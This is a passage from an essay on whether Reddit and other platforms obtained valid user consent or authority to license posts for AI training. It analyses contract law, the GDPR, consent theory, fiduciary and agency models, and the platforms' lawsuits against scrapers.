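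By this reasoning, a parent who got an email from Reddit about the new agreement and kept posting has probably accepted it as a matter of contract, though whether that amounts to consent in the fuller sense is a separate question. A parent who had already left has not accepted it. It is less clear that accepting the agreement today can widen the licence for a comment from 2016. Some courts distrust retroactive changes. In *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2012), another federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration agreement because the company could change it even for disputes that had already arisen, so its promise to arbitrate did not bind it. A court might treat a licence differently.

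Changing the terms after people have posted may also violate consumer protection law. In a February 2024 staff blog post, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that a company could be acting in an "unfair or deceptive" way if it changes its privacy policy to exploit data it already holds. The post did not have the force of law. Its authority came from the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, and from cases such as the one against Gateway Learning in 2004. Gateway had promised not to share its customers' information, then rewrote the policy and rented out information it had collected under that promise. In its settlement, it agreed not to apply such changes to data it had already collected unless customers opted in.

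After the change of government in 2025, the FTC's new leadership took down many of the agency's earlier posts on AI, but the Act remained in force. The order against Gateway expired in September 2024, after the usual 20 years, so it is now only an example of how the agency has applied the Act. A company that broke an old promise would still be at legal risk, but users can't sue under the FTC Act and depend on the agency to act. The argument is also weaker where there was no narrower promise to break. Reddit's licence was already broad when the parent posted, and Reddit could reply that the new sentence only spelled out what users had already allowed.

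Even users with a good claim may find it impractical to sue. In September 2026, X required all its users to accept new terms to keep using the app. The terms include a waiver of class actions, in which many people with the same complaint sue together. *X adds new anti-lawsuit provision to terms of service* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that this waiver was already in X's earlier terms. The new terms added a waiver of jury trials and clarified that Texas courts will hear disputes. Both waivers apply only where the law permits them. For a complaint about AI training, losing the class action matters much more than losing the jury trial. If a thousand comments bring a platform a couple of dollars a quarter, hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over their own comments, but millions of users together might.

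### Legitimate interests in Europe

European data protection law lets a company rely on a legal ground other than consent, which avoids the question of whether users accepted the new terms. Meta relies on "legitimate interests" to train AI on Europeans' public posts. On this ground, it claims that it doesn't need a woman's agreement to train on what she wrote publicly about her divorce on Facebook in 2012.

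To use this ground, a company must pass three tests. It must have a lawful interest, which can be commercial. The processing must be necessary for that interest, meaning that no less intrusive method would serve it just as well. And the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's, a judgment that depends partly on what those people could reasonably have expected. People also have a right to object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Meta offered an online form for objections and said it would honour them.

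A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. It accepted that building AI was a legitimate interest and that Meta had no equally effective alternative, since training takes very large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full. In the balancing test, the court gave weight to Meta's plan to use only public posts, which search engines could find anyway, and to strip out direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Meta had also told users about the plan, and they could object or make their posts private.

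The organisation also argued that Meta's plan to put Facebook and Instagram posts into the same training set would breach the Digital Markets Act, which stops the largest platforms from combining a person's data across services without consent. The court held that the plan did not combine data in the Act's sense, because Meta would not link a person's Facebook data to their Instagram data.

This ruling came in urgent proceedings, where a court examines the law only provisionally. A court in Schleswig rejected a similar application that August because the case was not urgent, so its decision added little on whether the training was lawful.

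Critics such as noyb think Meta should need users' consent before training on their posts. They cite a 2023 judgment by the EU's highest court that Meta could not rely on legitimate interests to personalise advertising without consent. If Meta needs consent to choose someone's ads, they argue, it surely needs consent to put years of their posts into an AI model. A defender of the Cologne ruling can answer that advertising builds a profile of one person to influence that person, while training looks for patterns across millions of people. That difference is real, but it is less reassuring for someone whose post the model can reproduce.

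The court's reasoning seems weakest on old posts. The woman who wrote about her divorce in 2012 could have expected strangers to read the post, and perhaps a search engine to list it, but she could hardly have expected a company to train a chatbot on it. The opt-out helps only if she heard about the plan in time, and few people use opt-outs. It does even less for other people mentioned in a post. Her former husband may not have a Facebook account and may never learn that the post exists, so he can't realistically object before the training starts.

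Necessity can also be challenged, because Meta could have asked users to opt in and trained only on the data of those who agreed. The court in effect answered that this would yield too little data. Critics can fairly reply that this shows only that asking is inconvenient for a company that wants more data than people would willingly give.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to settle part of this dispute in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would write into the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems, unless another law specifically requires consent. Companies would still have to pass the balancing test. Users would gain an unconditional right to object, so the woman in the example could refuse without giving a reason, but she would still have to hear about the training before it happened. The proposal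 can become law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

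## Whether accepting the terms was consent

Suppose Reddit's licence is valid and covers the 2016 comment about infant sleep. Whether the parent also consented to AI training depends on what they knew and whether they were free to refuse.

Some of the conditions are quick to check. Clicking "I agree" is better evidence of agreement than silence because it is a deliberate act. Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024) points out that many American privacy laws accept far less. If a website posts a privacy notice and people don't opt out, they count as having consented, even if they never opened the notice. Most adults are competent to accept a forum's terms, but some of Reddit's users are teenagers. The click meets the withdrawal condition least well, because the licence is irrevocable. Three conditions remain in dispute: whether the parent was informed, whether the agreement was specific enough to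 cover AI training, and whether it was voluntary.

### What people read before they click

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, invented a social network called NameDrop to find out what people accept when they join one. In June 2017, they asked 500 Americans aged 50 and over from a paid survey panel to evaluate the site before its launch. Participants could sign up at once, which meant accepting the privacy policy, or open the policy first. Everyone then had to go through the terms of service. The privacy policy let NameDrop switch on users' cameras and microphones without further notice and share their data with the US National Security Agency. The terms of service required each user to give NameDrop a kidney within six months and pay for the operation.

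Of the 500 participants, 388 accepted the privacy policy without opening it. The terms of service should have taken at least 16 minutes to read, but half the participants spent less than 32 seconds on them, and 417 accepted them. When the researchers asked about concerns, four people mentioned the clause about a kidney, one mentioned the clause about the camera and microphone, and nobody mentioned the clause about the security agency. In an earlier experiment with 543 undergraduates, 98% missed the clauses planted in the terms, including one that claimed each user's first-born child.

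These experiments may exaggerate the problem a little. The older participants had little at stake, and some may have noticed the kidney clause without reporting it. But the 83 people who rejected the terms had not spent significantly longer on them than those who accepted, so even a refusal is poor evidence of reading. Behaviour outside experiments looks similar. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study of more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' websites in 2007, in which fewer than 0.2% opened the terms. People's reports of their own reading are unreliable. In the same survey as the NameDrop test, participants claimed to have spent more than 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they joined.

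Reading the terms might not have helped users much. Solove describes an experiment by Ben-Shahar and Chilton in which simplifying a privacy notice had essentially no effect on how well people understood it. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, admits to not knowing enough to decide confidently whether to share personal information on Facebook.

Even people who read terms for research can disagree about what they contain. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. Two annotators read each service's terms and answered the same 59 questions about them. Their answers differed in 86 cases. In 57 of these, only one annotator reported any relevant information, and in the other 29 both did but reported different things. The annotators disagreed 24 times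 about Microsoft's Copilot, whose terms run across several documents and also cover other Microsoft products, but only twice about Mistral's Le Chat, whose terms are on a single web page.

A study of six chatbot services found that five stated in their terms that they trained on users' conversations unless the user opted out. For the sixth, Google's Gemini, an earlier study had found the equivalent statement in the privacy policy, which the terms did not include, so a user who carefully read only the terms would have missed it. This contrast suggests that clearer drafting would help careful readers, though the six-service study did not test ordinary users. It also covered chatbots, whose terms differ from a forum's licence.

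### Blanket assent

If consent required reading the terms, people would consent to hardly any modern contract. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn addressed this problem in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He argued that a customer who signs a standard form specifically agrees to the few terms the two sides discussed, such as the price, and gives a "blanket assent" to the rest, as long as they are not unreasonable and do not undermine the main bargain.

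Hillman and Rachlinski (2002), in *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age*, argued that courts should apply the same idea online. They accepted that consumers don't read standard terms and that businesses exploit this. But they argued that businesses usually know better than courts how to divide the risks of a transaction, so refusing to enforce ordinary terms could hurt customers too. Courts can instead strike out terms that are grossly unfair or that customers could not reasonably have expected.

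Under Llewellyn's theory, people who joined NameDrop didn't agree to give up a kidney, but they could still have agreed to an ordinary rule against spam. The experiments therefore do little to undermine the theory, which doesn't depend on anyone having read the form. Similarly, the parent could have agreed to let Reddit store the sleep comment, show it to strangers and copy it to a backup server, because a forum can't work without those permissions.

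AI training is harder to classify because it does far less harm than losing a kidney, but a forum can work without it. A parent who read the licence in 2016 might have imagined a newspaper quoting the comment or Reddit printing it in a book, but would hardly have imagined a program that learned from millions of comments and then gave its own advice about infant sleep. If people ask that program instead of visiting the forum, the licence may even undermine the main bargain, which was a place to talk to other parents. So blanket assent probably doesn't cover training on the 2016 comment.

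Scholars also disagree about whether people give blanket assent at all. The law professor Michelle Boardman thinks they do, because customers know the fine print is there, know they haven't read it, and trust that it doesn't depart far from what they imagine. Radin (2014), in *Of Priors and Disconnects*, replies that she knows of no research showing that people generally have this understanding, and that someone would have to check it market by market. Meiklejohn (1994), in *Castles in the Air*, had similarly called blanket assent in sales between large organisations a preconception that "lacks empirical support".

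The limited evidence suggests that people trust the fine print too much. Solove cites a Pew survey in which 52% of respondents wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential. This complicates Boardman's argument, because if people agree only to terms close to what they imagine, then the more they overestimate their protection, the less they have agreed to.

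### Free services and public posts

A defender of the platforms might say that the parent got something in return, since Reddit hosted the comment for free and found readers for it. Solove accepts that some people gladly exchange personal data for free services, and thinks the law should usually let them. There is nothing wrong in principle with exchanging comments for the use of a forum.

But people normally agree to an exchange before it happens. If a neighbour mows your lawn and takes your old bicycle in return, the exchange may be fair, but you never agreed to it. When the parent joined Reddit, the obvious exchange was that users saw advertisements and used the site for free. Advertising still brings Reddit far more money than data licensing does, so it is hard to argue that the free service depended on selling the archive. *Training AI on User-Generated Content* adds that platforms extended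 their licences to AI training without giving users anything more in return. The argument is stronger for someone who joined knowing that training was part of the exchange.

The sleep comment was also public, but that does not show that the parent consented to training. People often open something to the public while limiting what the public may do with it, as when a lecturer admits everyone but bans recording. The comment being public does weaken any complaint about privacy, and it may support a broader claim that training on public posts needs no permission. If that claim is right, the parent's consent was unnecessary, whether or not the parent gave it. Reddit cannot easily make this claim, since it forbids other developers to train on the same public comments without permission.

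### The comparison with biobanks

Medical research has a better precedent for consent to uses that nobody can yet describe. Biobanks collect blood, tissue and health information for future studies. UK Biobank recruited about half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They agreed to health research in general, because nobody could have listed the studies scientists would want to run 20 years later. Some of those studies now use machine-learning methods that few volunteers could have foreseen.

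If those volunteers gave valid consent, a person can agree to a kind of use without knowing every instance of it. This helps the platforms, because a critic can't defeat Reddit's licence merely by pointing out that nobody in 2016 had heard of ChatGPT.

Like the blood donors who authorise future trials, however, the volunteers knew what kind of use they were agreeing to. US federal rules on broad consent require a description of the research detailed enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to cover what the scientists later do. Reddit's older licence let the company do things such as copy and distribute a comment, but set no comparable limit on the purpose. UK Biobank's volunteers also went to an assessment centre to take part in research, and staff there could answer their questions. The parent accepted Reddit's licence as part of having an account, which they used to talk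 about a baby who wouldn't sleep.

Biobanks also have safeguards that apply after volunteers consent. UK Biobank checks researchers' applications against its stated purpose and operates under ethical oversight. Volunteers can withdraw, and can ask it to stop using their samples and data. No independent ethics committee has to approve Reddit's data licensing deals, and users can't withdraw a comment from training while leaving it on the forum.

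Withdrawal mainly protects against future use, both for UK Biobank's volunteers and for people whose comments are used to train AI. UK Biobank can't remove a volunteer's data from studies that scientists have already finished, and a developer can't readily remove a comment from a trained model. Reddit already has part of a withdrawal system, because it requires its partners to respect deletions. The comparison with UK Biobank would be much stronger if Reddit also limited the purposes of its licence, submitted each deal to independent review and let users withdraw without deleting their posts. Reddit could reasonably use simpler procedures than a biobank, since most comments are less sensitive than a medical record.

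### Consent that merely satisfies a rule

The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished two senses of consent in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), which helps explain why a click can be legally sufficient and still not seem like real consent. In the first sense, autonomous authorisation, a person intentionally permits a procedure that they substantially understand, while substantially free from others' control. In the second, the person only has to satisfy the rules of a hospital or a legal system. A patient who signs a form without reading it may satisfy the rules without authorising much, while a mature 15-year-old may fully authorise a treatment but be too young to give valid consent under the rules.

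Clicking "I agree" satisfies a rule of contract law. A defender can reply that companies can't know what their users are thinking, so they have to rely on some rule. Solove reports a related argument by the contract scholar Brian Bix that business would become unpredictable if people could escape contracts by showing that their consent was defective. This is a good reason to enforce ordinary terms, but it doesn't show that people authorised them. Faden and Beauchamp thought institutions should judge their consent rules by how well they secure autonomous authorisation. Clicking does badly by that standard, since in a study of software licences that Solove cites, making people click a box beside the terms raised readership by only 1%.

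Radin questions whether courts should enforce such terms as contracts. Enforcing a contract is state coercion, which the law usually justifies by saying that both sides voluntarily agreed to an exchange for their mutual benefit. She argues that this justification fails for much mass-market fine print and that nobody has yet found a better one. She doesn't demand perfect understanding, which perhaps no real contract achieves, but she thinks the justification falls far short of supporting some terms, such as those people don't know exist and those that remove every practical remedy.

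A training licence is not obviously that extreme. It leaves the parent's copyright in place, and the comment is worth a fraction of a cent a quarter. The licence looks worse when the same agreement also bars class actions, as X's does. Radin makes a strong case against treating the click as a complete justification. But she admits that she has no full theory of how closely a contract must match the ideal of free agreement, so her argument does not settle whether the training licence comes close enough.

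Nancy Kim takes that middle position in *Consentability* (2019), a book about when consent is possible. In the passages that Solove quotes, she describes consent as a sliding scale that should adjust to the context, and warns that perfect consent may be unattainable. She argues that people misjudge the future, but that this doesn't justify taking their decisions away from them. On this view, the parent's click has some value and may be enough for a trivial use.

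One click covers everything the parent will ever post. That might be enough consent for a joke about nappies, but it is much less convincing for an account of a child's illness, written years later under a username that relatives could recognise. When the parent joined, neither they nor Reddit could know whether the parent would post either.

### People who joined before generative AI

When people joined Reddit before the public had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT, their acceptance of the terms at sign-up is weak evidence that they consented to AI training. Reddit must therefore rely on what they did later, which in most cases was simply to stay on the site.

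*Training AI on User-Generated Content* argues that these members had to grant a license or leave, an ultimatum it paraphrases as "give us a license and you may continue to use our platform". It accepts that this may be enough to protect the companies legally, but regards it as an ethical failure.

Whether the ultimatum was coercive depends on what the members were entitled to. A shop that refuses to sell you bread unless you pay is making an offer, because you had no claim to the bread, but a shop that locks you in until you pay is making a threat. Reddit never promised to host anyone on the same terms forever, so asking for a new permission looks partly like an offer. But members had spent years building friendships, reputations and archives that they couldn't take with them. The longer someone had contributed, the more Reddit could make them lose if they refused.

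David Hume raised a similar problem about political consent in 1748. He compared people who supposedly consent to a government by remaining in the country to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep. The man doesn't accept the captain's authority by staying aboard when his only way to leave is to jump into the sea. Leaving Reddit is much easier, and many users would lose little by doing it. Leaving a platform is harder for an illustrator who finds all her customers on Instagram, or for a parent whose only support group for a child's rare disease is on Facebook.

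Even where leaving is easy, however, it would not have stopped Reddit from using old posts. Reddit's licence is perpetual, so a parent who closed their account in protest would have left the sleep comment under the same licence. To keep the comment out of future training sets, they would also have had to delete it. Staying therefore can't show that users agreed to the use of their old posts. At most, it shows that those who knew about the change agreed to the use of their new posts.

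Silence is also poor evidence of consent. *Training AI on User-Generated Content* cites experiments by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers about customers whom a seller had misled but whose contracts stated the truth in the fine print. Participants thought it unfair to hold the customers to these contracts, but the fine print made participants less likely to say they would complain publicly. Some long-standing members may therefore stay silent because they think they have already signed away the right to object.

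### People who joined after the deals were public

Suppose a student joins Reddit in the autumn of 2026. The user agreement states that Reddit may use her posts to train AI, and news organisations have been reporting on its deals for more than two years. The case for blanket assent is much stronger here, because a reasonable newcomer could expect the term. She can also refuse without losing an existing account, so Reddit is making her an offer. If she knows about the training and joins anyway, her consent to it is about as good as any consent people give online.

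Many new users won't know that their content may be used to train AI. The NameDrop experiments give no reason to think that they read the sentence about AI, and not every new user will have heard of a deal, even a public one. Users who don't know still give only blanket assent when they click, though to a more predictable set of terms than in 2016.

The terms she accepts may also change, because most platforms reserve the right to alter them. Solove compares accepting such terms to signing a blank cheque. The student's agreement can reasonably cover the training that Reddit describes when she joins. If Reddit later wanted to license her posts for building a synthetic version of her personality, her click in 2026 would be no better evidence of consent to that use than the parent's click was of consent to ordinary training.

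Her choice is also less free if every comparable forum imposes the same term. A programmer whose colleagues share all their fixes on one site may not be able to avoid it as easily as someone looking for film recommendations can avoid Reddit. Under the GDPR, if a company makes a service conditional on consent to data processing that the service doesn't need, European regulators presume that the person didn't give the consent freely. Even a well-informed newcomer's click would therefore probably not count as consent under European data protection law.

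### A weaker kind of permission

Solove would treat most of these clicks as "murky consent", which lies between full consent and none. Murky consent would allow only limited uses, and regulators could declare it invalid. A company relying on it would have a duty to seek agreement in a way that suits the risk, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests before its own, and avoid unreasonable risks to them or to society.

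The two Reddit users would fare differently under these duties. The student's posts might be usable for training if Reddit told her clearly and protected her from serious risks. Training on the parent's 2016 comment would probably go beyond the parent's reasonable expectations. Using either could breach the duty of loyalty, because a deal that earns Reddit money while chatbots draw people away from its forums may not put users first.

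Solove developed this idea for personal data, and it would need adapting for copyright licences. It also gives the user's click very little weight, because training that is expected, safe and in users' interests is justified mostly by how the company behaves. Solove keeps a role for the click because people would have too little freedom if governments decided every use of personal data. But a platform that must judge what is good for its users is already deciding for them, and the fact that they clicked doesn't explain why the platform should be the one to decide.

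## Whether a platform may decide on its users' behalf

Reddit presents itself both as a holder of rights in its users' posts and as an agent acting for those users. When it licenses posts to Google, it relies on rights that its users granted, as a tenant who sublets a spare room relies on rights granted by the lease. It sounds more like a letting agent when it sues companies that copy those posts without a licence. A letting agent acts for the owner of a house, and therefore has to follow the owner's instructions and pass on the rent. In its *Complaint* (2025) against the AI search company Perplexity, Reddit calls itself "a steward of its users' communities".

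If Reddit is only using a right that its users granted, its deals depend on the users' own consent, and the parent who wrote about infant sleep in 2016 probably didn't consent to AI training. Authority to speak for users would be a separate basis for the deals. A client who tells a lawyer to settle a case must honour the settlement even without having read it. Similarly, a platform that really represented its users might be able to agree to training for people who had never heard of the deal.

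### Agents, guardians and trustees

An agent acts for another person and under that person's control. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, the person can give the agent instructions and normally end the agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to. The parent can't tell Reddit to license the sleep comment to universities but not to Google, and the licence is irrevocable, so the parent can't dismiss Reddit either. The Restatement recognises irrevocable powers that people hold for their own benefit, such as a lender's power to sell a borrower's car after a default, but it doesn't count them as agency. Reddit's licence looks closer to the lender's power than to agency.

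Agents must also be loyal, so they can't keep money from the other side of a deal unless the person they act for knows the important facts and agrees. Reddit could argue that its "royalty-free" licence means users agreed to go unpaid. But the parent accepted that term years before Google offered any money, and even now users know the price only because someone told reporters.

A guardian can act without a person's permission only because that person can't decide for themselves. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise decision doesn't prove otherwise. Being too busy or bored to read the terms of service doesn't make someone incapable of deciding, so it doesn't give a platform a guardian's power. A guardian must also choose what is best for the person, and Reddit would struggle to show that licensing the sleep comment was best for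 the parent.

Trust law is especially strict about trustees making money from their position. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case from 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, although the child could never have obtained them. The judge worried that if trustees could keep such leases, they would rarely renew them for their beneficiaries.

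Platforms can make much the same argument as that trustee, since no user could have sold a single comment to Google. But if Reddit were a trustee, that argument would not entitle it to the licence fee. Trustees can take reasonable payment for their work when the terms of the trust or a court allow it, so Reddit could perhaps keep part of the fee to cover the cost of running its Data API and negotiating the contract.

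Reddit isn't breaking the law by keeping the fee, because it never agreed to be its users' agent or trustee. For the same reason, it can't claim an agent's or trustee's authority to decide for them.

### Political representatives

Political representatives have more freedom than agents. A member of parliament can vote against her constituents' wishes and still represent them. This makes political representation a more promising model for a platform with millions of users who disagree.

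The political theorist Hanna Pitkin examined what such representation requires in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). On one view, which she traced to Thomas Hobbes, a representative is anyone whom others have authorised to act for them. Hobbes's subjects authorise their ruler once and can't take it back, so a company with a perpetual and irrevocable licence would easily qualify. Pitkin objected that this view can't distinguish representing people well from representing them badly. A rival view requires representatives to answer to people afterwards, for instance at an election, but it sets no standard for what they should do before then. Pitkin argued that representatives must act in people's interests and respond to their wishes. They may go against those wishes, but not persistently, and they owe an explanation when they do.

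Reddit does badly on authorisation and accountability. Its shareholders elect the board, and one class of stock carries ten votes per share. Some users could buy shares when Reddit went public in 2024, but that gave them votes as investors, in proportion to what they could afford. Users can complain or leave, and Reddit has to care about that because it depends on advertising. But leaving is a weak substitute for a vote, since Reddit keeps its licence to everything the person wrote.

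It is harder to judge from outside whether Reddit acts in its users' interests, because Reddit hasn't published its contract with Google. To apply Pitkin's test, users would need at least the contract and Reddit's reasons for signing it.

### What users would have agreed to

A platform could instead argue that its users would have agreed if it had asked them. Doctors rely on this kind of hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient. They can't ask, waiting would be dangerous, and most people would want the operation.

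Reddit could ask its users for consent when they log in, so it doesn't have to rely on what they would have agreed to. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Even if you would have sold me your painting for $100 last Monday, I can't take it today and leave $100 on the table.

Hypothetical consent may still matter. David Enoch argued in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) that autonomy includes both having the final say over your life and living in line with your deepest commitments. What you would have agreed to can't replace your final say, but it may show that a decision fits your commitments. A programmer who wants everyone to have free access to knowledge has less reason to feel alienated by a training deal than a novelist who despises chatbots.

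Even then, users who would agree to training in principle might not have agreed to the deal Reddit signed. Many might have asked for a share of the money, a time limit or a ban on military uses.

### Information fiduciaries

The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed giving platforms some of the duties of fiduciaries, such as doctors and lawyers, who must act loyally towards people who depend on them. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) argues that users depend on online companies in a similar way. The companies know a great deal about their users, who know little about the companies and can't check what they do with the data. Balkin would therefore impose duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. In later work he added that these duties should follow the data, so that a platform could share it only with companies under the same obligations.

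Balkin's proposal would improve a data licensing deal. Reddit already requires its partners to respect deletions, and the proposal would turn such promises into duties owed to users, which the parent might be able to enforce.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that directors of Delaware companies already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. Directors can't be fully loyal to both shareholders and users when profits conflict with users' interests. Khan and Pozen thought that Facebook's advertising business depended on working against its users, whereas medicine doesn't depend on working against patients, even if a doctor may be tempted to order an unnecessary test. They also feared that the proposal would distract from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies.

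Balkin replied that directors have to pursue profits within the law. If a statute gave companies duties to their users, directors would have to obey it, just as they obey laws on pollution. This answer works well where the duty is clear, as with a ban on selling deleted posts, but less well where directors must use their judgement. Suppose Google offers Reddit one price for posts it can use for any purpose and a lower price for posts it can use only in search. Both contracts might be lawful. Reddit is a Delaware corporation, and its share price fell in July 2026 when it had no new deal to announce, so its directors would probably prefer the contract that pays more.

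Even if Balkin's proposal worked perfectly, fiduciary duties would restrict what Reddit can do with its power over users' posts without justifying that power. Similarly, a surgeon owes her patient loyalty but still needs consent to operate. Balkin also doesn't object to platforms making money from data, so Reddit could probably keep the fee.

### What only a platform can do

The best argument for letting platforms decide is practical. Developers can copy public posts without asking anyone, and they have done so on a huge scale. In its complaint against Perplexity, Reddit alleges that three data-scraping companies opened almost three billion Google results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit also says it tracked its data to Perplexity with the digital equivalent of marked banknotes, and that Perplexity cited Reddit forty times as often after Reddit told it to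 stop.

The parent could never have discovered this. They also could not realistically have sued, because American authors must register a work before suing for infringement, and the fee is far more than a comment earns. A platform can detect and block copying, pay lawyers, and offer developers a contract that requires them to behave better. Hamilton reports that Google's contract requires it to comply with Reddit's user terms and privacy policy. Without the deal, Google might have obtained the same posts without taking on those duties.

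This is a strong argument for having somebody act for users, but it doesn't follow that whoever acts may keep the proceeds. German law has rules for people who look after someone else's affairs without being asked, such as a neighbour who repairs your roof during a storm while you are away. The neighbour must do what you would presumably want, tell you as soon as possible and, unless delay is dangerous, wait for your decision. You may have to reimburse the neighbour for the tiles, but the neighbour must hand over anything gained from the work. By analogy, a platform that stepped in to protect its users' posts in an emergency would owe them a prompt explanation and a chance to decide. The emergency becomes a weaker excuse as time passes, and Reddit has been selling access since early 2024.

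### Whom Reddit's lawsuits serve

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots copied Reddit's forums to train the chatbot Claude. Its claims included breach of contract and trespass to its servers, but not copyright infringement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright, and in March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she described the claims as partly about "privacy covenants owed to users". Her order decides only which court will hear the dispute, and the passages that read as if Reddit had proved its case rest on Reddit's allegations.

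Reddit argues that its user agreement binds Anthropic. Anthropic's lawyer called this "an allegation of a bargain". A user who never read the agreement could likewise dispute having made a bargain with Reddit, but that argument is weaker if the user clicked "I agree".

Reddit's contract claim could also be stronger than its users' copyright claims. Rijo notes that fair use is a defence to copyright claims but not to contract claims. If training on the sleep comment is fair use, the parent would lose a copyright case against Anthropic, but Reddit might still win for breach of contract, enforcing a right of its own that no user ever had.

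The other case began in October 2025, when Reddit sued Perplexity, the data company SerpApi and two other firms in New York. Reddit relies mainly on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing technical barriers that control access to copyrighted works. It alleges that SerpApi collects Reddit text by disguising its software as human visitors to get past Google's defences against bots. The case is mostly about retrieval, because Reddit alleges that Perplexity uses this text to answer questions.

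In its motion to dismiss, SerpApi (2026) accused Reddit of trying to become "the toll collector" for content it doesn't own, and said that users wrote over 99.99% of the material on the site. Reddit conceded in its *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026) that it isn't an exclusive licensee of its users' posts, but claimed "authority from its users to protect their content".

The court largely sided with Reddit in a decision that *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* dates to 31 July 2026. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that Reddit didn't need to own the posts because the DMCA lets "any person injured" sue. The court also found it plausible that Reddit had authorised Google's defences, given the rights users had granted and Reddit's contract with Google. Google's own suit against SerpApi had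 failed, at least for now, because Google hadn't plausibly alleged that it had the copyright owners' authority, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*.

The New York court dismissed Reddit's claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment because they were really about copying, which federal copyright law covers. It also dismissed one of the DMCA claims against SerpApi, which concerned tools for defeating protections against copying, because Google's protections control access to the content but not what people do with it afterwards. Reddit's other claims, including its main DMCA claims, can proceed, but the allegations remain unproven. Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit* reports that by mid-November 2026 Perplexity had given up trying to hire a law firm that once represented Reddit.

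Of the three injuries that the court accepted, two concern Reddit's own interests and the third depends partly on its users' interests. The first was lost profit, since Perplexity had less reason to buy a licence if it could get the posts through SerpApi. The second was harm to the copyright in posts that Reddit wrote itself. The third was harm to Reddit's reputation. If scrapers keep posts that people have deleted, users may stop talking candidly about subjects such as addiction or fertility. If the parent had also written about postnatal depression and later deleted the post, they would have a real interest in Reddit winning this point.

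Reddit's interests diverge from its users' if Perplexity offers to pay. Reddit complained that Perplexity would do anything "other than enter into an agreement with Reddit directly", which suggests that an agreement would solve Reddit's problem. An agreement would also help users who care about deletion, if Perplexity kept its promises. A user who objects to any AI company using their posts would get nothing, and Reddit could drop the lawsuit without asking them. Any damages would also go to Reddit.

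Other users may not want this protection. Masnick (2026) argues in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* that attempts to charge AI companies for access to the open web end up locking out everyone else. Some people posted on Reddit so that anyone could find their advice.

Reddit's opponents aren't obviously better spokesmen for its users. A SerpApi press release (2026) quotes the company's founder, Julien Khaleghy, praising the millions of people who posted "publicly, freely, and in good faith". Oxylabs, another defendant, said in Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* that no company should claim to own public data that doesn't belong to it. Both companies make money by collecting such data, and users didn't choose them to speak for them either.

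### People who never accepted the terms

Even if every account holder gave perfect consent, some of the people they wrote about would not have consented. The baby in the 2016 comment is now about ten. The parent was entitled to make many decisions for the child, perhaps including whether to describe the child's sleep to strangers, but could not give Reddit the power to decide for the child in whatever way suits Reddit. If the comment mentions an illness, the child may one day object to a use that neither the parent nor Reddit considered.

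The same problem arises for anyone a user quotes, photographs or describes. Removing names is only a partial fix because, as Oh and colleagues explain, people can still be identifiable from their connections and the communities they join. They add that under EU case law, stricter rules apply to data that merely allows someone to infer a sensitive fact, such as an illness, even if the inference is wrong. A photograph of a support group could therefore raise problems for everyone in it, no matter which member posted it and accepted the terms.

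Children who open their own accounts have accepted the terms, but American law often lets minors cancel their contracts. That right may not help them much online. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2008), school students objected to the archiving of their essays by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking service whose terms they had accepted because their schools required it. A federal trial court held that they couldn't cancel the agreement while keeping its benefits. An appeals court later ruled for the company on fair use grounds, without deciding the contract question. Even if a 14-year-old's acceptance of Reddit's terms is legally binding, it would be odd to treat it as choosing Reddit as a representative for life.

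When users die, their copyright normally passes to their heirs, who may not know that the account existed. The GDPR doesn't cover dead people's personal data, although EU countries can make their own rules for it. Hypothetical consent is more useful for dead users than for living ones, because a platform can't ask the dead. A person who spent years releasing free software might well have welcomed training, while someone who regularly deleted old posts probably wouldn't have. A platform that wanted to respect their wishes would need to look for evidence of them, or let users leave instructions, as some people do about organ donation.

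Former members are easier to help, but Reddit's arrangements don't serve them well. Closing a Reddit account removes the username from old posts but leaves the text in place, and the former member can no longer log in to delete it. Google's duty to respect deletions is therefore little help to a parent who closed their account in 2017 without first deleting the sleep comment.

### How a platform could become a representative

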